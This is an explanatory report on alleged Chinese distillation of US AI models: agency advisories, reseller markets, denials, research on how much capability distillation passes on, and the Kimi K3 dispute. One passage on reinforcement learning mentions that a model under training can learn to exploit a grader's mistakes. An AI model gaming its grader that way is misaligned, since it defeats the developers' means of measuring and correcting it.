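The agencies went further than Anthropic had in February by naming the Chinese models that benefited. They said DeepSeek used the data to train R1 and V3, MiniMax to improve M2, and StepFun to improve Step 4. They also said Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, though the accusation about K3 was already in dispute. The skills they said the companies were after were commercial features as much as frontier capabilities. DeepSeek's ranged from legal work to creative writing, and Alibaba's included customer-service dialogue and creating images and characters.

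Some of the dates cannot be right. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled the models they listed for it between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Only some of the older GPT-4 family on the list were available in time to help train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, came out a month later.

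The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have put everything they knew about the company's use of American models under one heading that covered too short a period. If so, DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3. But the agencies' sentence would then no longer support the claim people most want to test, that American models made the first R1 possible. Very little on the agencies' list besides GPT-4 and GPT-4o supports that claim.

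The agencies' list for Moonshot has different problems. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counted 18 American models on it. One is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. Moonshot could have downloaded it and collected as many answers as it liked on its own computers, without needing a false account. Another entry, "Nano Banana", is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies list separately. The list also includes GPT-3, from 2020, which Moonshot's own models had overtaken long before mid-2025.

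These mistakes suggest that the agencies gathered every mention of an American model they could find without separating authorised from unauthorised use. The length of the lists is therefore weak evidence of the scale of wrongdoing. The mistakes do not disprove the campaigns, which several American companies had already reported.

It is also hard to tell how much the advisory confirms independently. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot name the models the companies used but don't explain how the agencies traced the requests. Anthropic had been sharing indicators with the authorities since at least February, so the agencies may partly have been repeating what US companies told them. They may equally have had their own intelligence that they could not publish.

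The advisory's most ambitious claim is that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' AI development rather than a supplement. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. A large number of requests shows that a company wanted the answers enough to pay for them and take risks, but not what share of the finished model's ability came from them. Billions of tokens is also what an open project such as Olmo 3 uses in a single stage of training. Supporting the claim would require comparing distillation with everything else the companies do, including pre-training and their own reinforcement learning.

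The agencies also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, where the company explains that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that $5.6 million is not what it cost to develop the model, but that is true whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything, and anyone who quoted the figure as the full cost was ignoring the company's own explanation.

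### Evidence from Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. One example, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, involved 10,750 training items, about a fifth as many as Stanford's Alpaca dataset.

The people who wrote these documents knew what they had done with the data, whereas an outsider reading a provider's logs has to guess from a pattern of requests whether someone trained a model. But the documents include only what researchers were willing to disclose. A university group that reports a dataset in a paper probably regards it as normal science, and a small dataset made this way is little evidence of whether a company ran thousands of false accounts. The review is therefore better evidence that distillation is common in Chinese research than that any of the six companies did what the agencies allege.

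### The market for access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but many people there want to use it. Reseller networks supply them by obtaining access to American models and reselling it. The American agencies call these resellers "transfer stations" and describe them as a grey market. The agencies say distillers have also bought access through cloud platforms and through aggregators, which offer models from many companies through a single service.

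Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and carried requests from both distillers and unrelated customers, who could include programmers wanting help with an app. SCSP also notes that the presence of a relay does not prove that every customer is distilling. The three developers therefore did not necessarily set up the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's reports, and some may have belonged to resellers who also served other people.

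The business is profitable partly because a heavy user can get much more from an American company's fixed monthly subscription than the same money would buy through the API. Suppose a $200 subscription allows as much use as $1,000 would buy at API prices. A reseller that divides it among ten customers at $40 each takes in $400, and each customer gets $100 worth of use. The agencies say Chinese companies have also exploited this price gap themselves, by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. According to ClawBeat, some suppliers lower their costs further by using stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys.

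Resellers can sell transcripts as well as access, because customers' requests and Claude's answers pass through them and they can keep copies. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic found that Chinese developers had bought such transcripts. A developer can then train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, and the customers who sent them may not know. Anthropic would see only ordinary use by those customers. Counts of suspicious exchanges can therefore miss this data entirely, so they could be too low as well as too high.

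The resale trade also makes the restriction on sales to China partly self-defeating. Ordinary customers whom Anthropic turns away may buy from resellers instead, and their payments support networks that distillers can also use. Selling directly to China would take some of that business from resellers, but Anthropic would have to give up a restriction it says it imposes for national security.

### Denials and silence

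The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. This silence is not an admission, since a company that faces possible American sanctions has little to gain from discussing its training data. Alibaba was already challenging its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

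Others have defended the Chinese companies. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American claims as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

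The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and again defended distillation as common practice. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over the accusations, but said it was willing to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold. The statement did not address the false accounts or the resellers.

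The spokesperson made one specific counter-charge, that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. This is plausible, since many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. But a company that distills an open-weight model usually has the owner's permission. The same applies to Moonshot's use of gpt-oss-20b, which the American agencies counted against the company.

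## How much capability can a model's answers pass on?

The number of answers a developer collects is a poor predictor of how much its model improves. Researchers can measure the improvement in experiments where they choose both the teacher and student models and control all the data. Their results have changed a lot since 2023, mostly because open student models became more capable and some teacher models began to output their reasoning.

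### Early students copied the style

In the months after ChatGPT's release, several groups trained small open models on its answers and announced that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using open models of up to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and other public collections of its answers.

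On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the student models did no better than before, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Yet when crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, they rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal or better.

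The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training it did so in 81 per cent. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Crowd workers with no expertise and little time mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones.

Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If ChatGPT's answer contains a fact the student model never learned, the student mostly learns to guess in the same confident tone. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. After training on 6,000 questions and answers written in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, the same model's score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, which closed almost two thirds of the gap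 with ChatGPT.

The student models also produced less toxic text because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. So ordinary conversations can pass on some of a teacher model's safety behavior, though avoiding toxic language is much easier than resisting a determined attacker.

### Reasoning models changed the result

By 2025 the open base models were far stronger, and DeepSeek had a teacher, R1, whose reasoning it could use in full. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 samples from R1. To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table compares that model with the distilled model of the same size.

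| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen methods that a model sometimes uses on its own, and a small model finds fewer good ones. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on two smaller models failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A small model can still gain from reinforcement learning if it has already learned enough mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3 on AIME this way, while its ordinary version scored 7.9.

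The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters and went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that distils someone else's model avoids this cost. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

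Later the same month, a Stanford-led group found in *s1* that far fewer examples could be enough (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 59,000 questions and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed the questions that a Qwen model could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0. The score reached 56.7 when the researchers also made the model keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The Gemini model that wrote the reasoning scored 60.0.

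AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means the student solved 15 instead of 8. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave 11 correct answers, and training on all 59,000 gave 16. The choice of questions seems to matter, but the one-problem difference between 15 and 16 is too small to show that training on the full set works better.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model's pre-training data already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces merely activated it. This would explain why so little data worked in 2025 when 150 million tokens had failed in 2023. If so, the result depends heavily on the student model. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later challenged the study's separate claim that performance rises steadily with the length of reasoning. Most of that pattern came from cutting the model's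 reasoning short at the lower end, and models that had never been distilled showed it too. This criticism does not apply to the gain from training on the traces.

More data still helps. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size as s1 trained on 800 times as many examples and beat it by 16 points on AIME. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples. It averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. Part of this lead may come from differences in testing. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2 on GPQA Diamond, but DeepSeek reported 49.1, which would shrink the lead on that test from 20.5 points to 4.6.

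### Why traces are worth more than answers

R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of mathematics contests from 2024. Training a student model on the full reasoning adjusts it at each of those tokens, rather than only at the few in the final answer. The reasoning also includes what R1 did when its first approach failed. GPT-4o, which answers directly and rarely goes back over its work, used 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7 per cent of the set, while R1 solved 61.8 per cent.

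A reasoning trace can be useful even if its conclusion is wrong. Only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in s1's training set were correct. When Guha and colleagues had a GPT model remove incorrect mathematics answers, the student trained on the remaining examples averaged 40.0, slightly less than the 41.6 it averaged when trained on the same number of examples chosen at random. The student seems to learn how to work through a problem, such as when to check a step or try another method, and it can learn that from an attempt that reaches the wrong answer.

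Companies that hide their models' traces usually show a summary instead. A summary keeps the main steps but tends to leave out the dead ends, so the student model is trained on few examples of noticing a mistake and turning back. Lambert says in a post on his natolambert Substack that data without the original reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on. He has built models this way, but this is his judgement, and he cites no experiment comparing the two kinds of data.

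*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) tries to get around the problem by having the teacher give a brief solution and then expand it, so the student can train on visible text alone. DeepSeek had a similar aim when it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The resulting explanation may be clear, but a teacher that already has the answer doesn't need to search for it, so the text probably contains few of the false starts that make a real reasoning trace useful.

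Hiding a model's reasoning protects less when the model works as an agent. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the customer's computer, so the customer can record every action and its result. This record of a whole task, called a trajectory, shows much of the method even without the reasoning between steps.

### The strongest teacher is often not the best

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on what makes good training data for reasoning. In most of them, they changed one thing, generated 31,600 examples and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they compared teachers on mathematics questions, the student averaged 44.2 after training on answers from QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, and 41.6 after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was also the better teacher on code questions. Yet R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B on several of the tests, by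 23 points on one set of science and mathematics problems.

The finding also holds for agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had five teacher models carry out software and command-line tasks, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 trajectories from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the tasks but the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9 on three tests, while the other four students averaged between 16.5 and 18.6. The researchers ranked GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model from Z.ai, as the best teacher. The student of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a higher unweighted average, so GLM-4.7's lead over Kimi depends on how the researchers weighted the tests.

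Raoof and colleagues did not test why Codex was such a poor teacher. It is the only closed model of the five, so its hidden reasoning may be part of the reason. Length may also matter, because an expert's short solution can skip steps that a weaker student needs. Students learned more when the researchers dropped trajectories with fewer than five turns, even after allowing for the extra text. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the traces of OpenAI's open-weight models as generally concise and R1's as more detailed.

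According to Lambert, the Olmo and OpenThoughts projects have also had a very hard time switching to the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning data that builds partly on earlier open datasets. Other researchers have also used open-weight models as teachers. For *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), GLM-5.2 generated most of the roughly 430,000 agent trajectories.

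If a free model can teach as well as Claude, a developer has less reason to pay for thousands of false accounts. But these experiments used small student models, and a large student may learn more from a very strong teacher.

### A formula for the student's performance

There is some support for this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Apple researchers. They trained many pairs of teachers and students, with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss. Loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. They found that this formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1 per cent:

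$$L_S = L_T + h\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{g}$$

The factor $h$ depends on how good the teacher is, both in itself and compared with the student:

$$h = L_T^{-p}\left[1+\left(\frac{L_T}{k\widetilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f}\right]^{-qf}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results.

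In the first equation, everything after $L_T$ is the gap between student and teacher. The gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, because $N_S$ and $D_S$ are in the denominators. It widens as the teacher improves, because a very capable teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose a better teacher lowers $L_T$ from 2.4 to 2.2 but widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. The student's loss then rises from 2.6 to 2.7, so the student is worse even though its teacher improved. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap.

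For a fixed amount of training text, a larger student model learns best from a stronger teacher. A student with several hundred billion parameters may therefore benefit from training on Claude's answers even if an 8-billion-parameter student would not.

The study also finds that distillation is more efficient than ordinary pre-training if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. A company that buys answers from Claude meets the first condition, because Anthropic has already paid to train the teacher. But Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, while an API customer fine-tunes on text, so their formula can't be used to estimate how much a student would gain from a million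 of Claude's answers.

### What a teacher can add to reinforcement learning

A teacher's answers cannot replace a student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, because the method works by comparing those attempts with each other. DeepSeek had R1 try each question 16 times and gave every attempt a score, $r_i$. The training program then calculated how much better or worse than average each one was:

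$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. A perfect answer from Claude would not show which of the student's own habits lead to success. The student could still train on it, but that would be supervised fine-tuning.

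If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the student learns nothing from the question. A teacher can help by bringing the student to the point where some attempts succeed. Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three agent tests only from 2.7 to 3.6. Fine-tuning the model on a teacher's trajectories first raised the average to 15.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7.

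Reinforcement learning can also greatly reduce the number of teacher examples a student model needs. On a wider set of seven tests, a student trained on 10,000 teacher examples and then with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9, while one trained on 100,000 teacher examples without reinforcement learning averaged 27.4. But the reinforcement learning used 24 chips for about 46 hours, so a developer short of chips might prefer to buy more teacher answers.

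A teacher can also help choose the tasks. Raoof and colleagues sent candidate tasks to GPT-5 and kept those that drew the longest responses, on the theory that these were the harder ones. Training on these tasks raised the student's average from 14.1 to 17.4, even though a different model supplied the trajectories. The method works even though GPT-5 hides its reasoning, because it needs only the length of the responses.

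Grading by a frontier model is probably less valuable. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result at almost no cost. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score R1's reasoning because the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Model graders are more useful for writing and open-ended questions, which a program can't check. Even there, Lambert argues that a frontier model would add little and cost too much for the number of attempts involved. DeepSeek used its own V3 model to judge helpfulness.

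### On-policy distillation

A newer method combines the student's own attempts with a teacher's detailed guidance. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher rates every token in it. The rating is the difference between two logarithms, that of the teacher's probability for the token and that of the student's:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

In the earlier example, "The film was", suppose the student gives "purple" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student writes "purple", the rating is −3.7 and training makes the word less likely. If the student writes "great", which has a probability of 0.10 under the student and 0.30 under the teacher, the rating is +1.1. An answer of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 ratings, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it one score.

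On-policy distillation avoids a weakness of training on stored answers. A student trained only on a good teacher's work has no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of taking it somewhere unfamiliar, this will happen at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step tasks. As *Open-MOPD* (2026) explains, on-policy training text changes along with the student, so the teacher's ratings cover the situations the student gets into.

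Developers use several teachers to combine skills that are hard to train together. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) from Xiaomi and Peking University made three copies of a fine-tuned model and used reinforcement learning to make each copy a specialist in a different skill. The original model then attempted tasks of all three kinds, and the matching specialist rated each attempt. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the specialists' stored answers. The table gives the average score for each skill.

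| Skill | Original model | Specialist teacher | Trained on stored answers | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.0 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| Following instructions | 63.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| Software engineering | 35.8 | 51.2 | 45.8 | 50.4 |

Training on stored answers passed on the whole gain in following instructions. In software engineering, where one task can take many steps, it closed only 65 per cent of the gap, while on-policy distillation closed 95 per cent. The size of this advantage is disputed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on stored answers did as well as on-policy distillation.

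Large developers already use on-policy distillation. DeepSeek reports using more than ten teachers for V4, along with their full probabilities, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student trained from seven specialists that needed just one number from the teacher for each token it wrote.

An ordinary customer of Claude can't get even that number. Ma and colleagues also found that training was stable only when the teachers and student came from the same original model. On-policy distillation is therefore mainly a way for a company to combine its own models. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) points out that the student must already perform adequately before the method works, so a rival's answers can still help at an earlier stage.

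### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher, though usually only by a little. When Xiaomi applied its method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, the student beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests by at most 1.8 points and fell short on the other two by up to 2.2. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students do better than weaker teachers. Their formula doesn't quite capture this, because with positive constants it always gives the student a slightly higher loss than the teacher.

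To do much better than its teacher, a student model needs information that the teacher's typical answers do not contain, and a program that checks answers can provide some of it. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of AIME problems in a single attempt, but it solved 90 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. A developer could train the student on only the correct attempts, which are better than R1's usual answers. This should help most on hard problems, though Guha and colleagues gained nothing from filtering answers for their small student.

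The other source is reinforcement learning, in which the student can discover methods that the teacher never used. A distiller can therefore build a model that surpasses the teacher, but it needs its own computing power to do so.

### From small students to frontier models

Tone and format pass to a student model most easily, followed by narrow skills that a few thousand examples can cover. Competition mathematics also takes little training to transfer now, provided the base model already contains knowledge of the subject. Broad factual knowledge is hard to transfer because the student would need training closer in scale to pre-training.

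Agent skills transfer well but unevenly. Raoof and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 trajectories. Its score rose from 29.1 to 54.0 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, and from 7.5 to 26.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The model did worse on medical tasks than a rival model trained on a different open dataset.

The supply of good tasks limited this training more than the supply of answers did. The student stopped improving after about 31,600 examples when the researchers collected more attempts at the same tasks, but it kept improving when they rewrote one set of tasks in thousands of new ways. Lambert also says finding prompts is often the hardest part, which would help explain why distillers want real users' conversations as well as Claude's answers.

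It is uncertain how far these results apply to a company like Moonshot or Alibaba. Most of the students had 32 billion parameters or fewer and started far behind their teachers, so they had a lot to gain. A model close to the frontier has less to learn from each answer, though its size should let it learn from a stronger teacher. The amounts of data differ too. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. At 30 exchanges per task, that would be almost a million tasks, nearly ten times the largest set that Raoof and colleagues tried. They warn that their trends may not continue at that scale.

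Lambert expects a frontier teacher to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark. Some good answers from the teacher would give the student model a start, but the developer would then have to produce and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that as this later work grows, distillation accounts for a shrinking share of a model's final performance. This view fits the experiments on small models, but nobody appears to have published a controlled test on a near-frontier model.

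## How much of China's AI progress is owed to distillation?

No outsider has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from the answers of American models, and published estimates vary widely. The highest come from the US government. In September the American security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, according to the television station KEYT. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded in November that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic had written in February that the Chinese developers' advances depended on such extraction "in significant part".

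Toner told senators in April that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. Lambert gives it even less weight. He wrote in Interconnects in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor even in post-training, meaning the stages after pre-training, and by July he thought its contribution was shrinking. Kratsios, of the White House, acknowledged in April that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

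None of these estimates has a unit, and there may be no single correct percentage. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, reinforcement learning alone added 0.9 points to a small model's average score, fine-tuning on a teacher's work alone added 12.4, and the two together added 19.0. Removing the teacher would lose 18.1 points, or 95 per cent of the combined gain, while removing reinforcement learning would lose 6.6 points, or 35 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because each stage makes the other more effective, so the teacher's share depends on how the extra gain from combining them is divided.

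A better question is how much later a Chinese model would have reached the same level without answers from American models. Its developer would still have had other teachers, including its own older models and other companies' open-weight models. Claude's or GPT's contribution is therefore the gain over the next best teacher, which is smaller than the gain over having no teacher.

### Counting tokens

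Lambert roughly estimated how much text Anthropic's February figures represent by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compared the result with Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. The table applies his assumption to each developer and to the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
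|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 times |
| Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16.4 million | 164 billion | 410 billion | 8 to 21 times |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion | 14 to 36 times |

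Lambert thinks the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected between them could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He expected DeepSeek's much smaller collection to have a "negligible" effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had gathered it without most of the company knowing. He may be underestimating DeepSeek's data a little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into other models, and DeepSeek could have collected nearly that many from Claude. But those were small models that started far behind R1, unlike DeepSeek's next flagship.

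The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a token received. A coding agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The 30 exchanges then contain 465,000 tokens, or 15,500 each, which is well within Lambert's range, but only 30,000 of those tokens are new. At that rate, the 16.4 million exchanges would amount to 254 billion tokens with repeats included, but only 16.4 billion new tokens, which is fewer than in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. MeriTalk reported that the American agencies spoke only of billions of tokens, which fits the lower count better.

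Even an exact count would be a poor measure of value. Lambert notes that developers mostly use a strong model to clean up and refine data they already have, so they use many tokens to produce a few good training examples. Some of MiniMax's exchanges were probably ordinary programming. A stronger model is also not always a better teacher. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out whatever the same companies collected from other American providers.

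### What distillation saves in computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Given this gap, Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of the computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs.

A better method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. Most do not, because American companies can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs, and some innovations save more in larger training runs. Training on a rival's outputs does favour the follower, because the leader can learn from a stronger model only if it built that model itself.

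Epoch admits that its evidence on the size of this advantage is patchy. Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers reached scores on GPQA that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training, and scores on a mathematics test that would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Epoch finds the gap between these results suspicious and looks for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI distilled GPT-5-mini from the much larger GPT-5, and human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time, though GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

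From this evidence, Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower's computing power several times as effective, but not ten times. A threefold saving is worth a little under six months of progress if the effective computing power behind the best models grows tenfold a year, and about four months if it grows thirtyfold. The true saving from American teacher models is probably smaller, because most of the evidence comes from small student models and because a developer could get part of the same saving from an open-weight teacher.

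### Does reinforcement learning make distillation more or less important?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argued in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation has become more valuable over the past year as reinforcement learning has become more important. He wrote that Chinese developers no longer have to build practice environments from scratch because they can use American models as teachers and improve quickly at much lower cost.

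Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters mostly in the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement over a base model, a million good answers from Claude could bring a developer close to the frontier, but such answers now help much less.

Thompson and Lambert also disagree about grading. Thompson's argument implies that a frontier model could score the student's attempts. Lambert called this "insanely expensive" in *Open models recap*, a podcast he recorded with the engineer Florian Brand. He recalled that one American company's final run had involved 20 to 40 million attempts.

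Cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. If grading each attempt took 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, each grade would cost 28 cents, and 30 million grades would cost $8.4 million. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so it could afford that.

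Lambert's other objections are stronger. Frontier models respond slowly, which would leave expensive chips idle, and a smaller grader built for the task may work just as well. A single training run would also need thirty million grades, slightly more than the 28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's spring campaign, and the American provider could interrupt the run at any time.

Thompson's argument is stronger for the start of reinforcement learning, when a teacher's examples can help a model that would otherwise fail every attempt. A small amount of distilled data may therefore be more useful than it used to be, even as its share of training shrinks. Lambert partly agrees. He thinks samples from Claude or GPT could gain a Chinese developer "a few months" in a field that is new to it. The advantage doesn't last, because other models soon learn the same skill and can be used as teachers instead.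 In February he thought Claude's work as an agent was unusually useful to copy, but he expected it to become less so within months.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, it came first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its headline from this result. K3 came second on one broad index of tests and third on another, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

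Moonshot was more modest, saying K3 still had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The gap was larger in cyberattack tests. K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of writing exploits, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

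On 22 July Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government got this information. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the same day that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Researchers interviewed for Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

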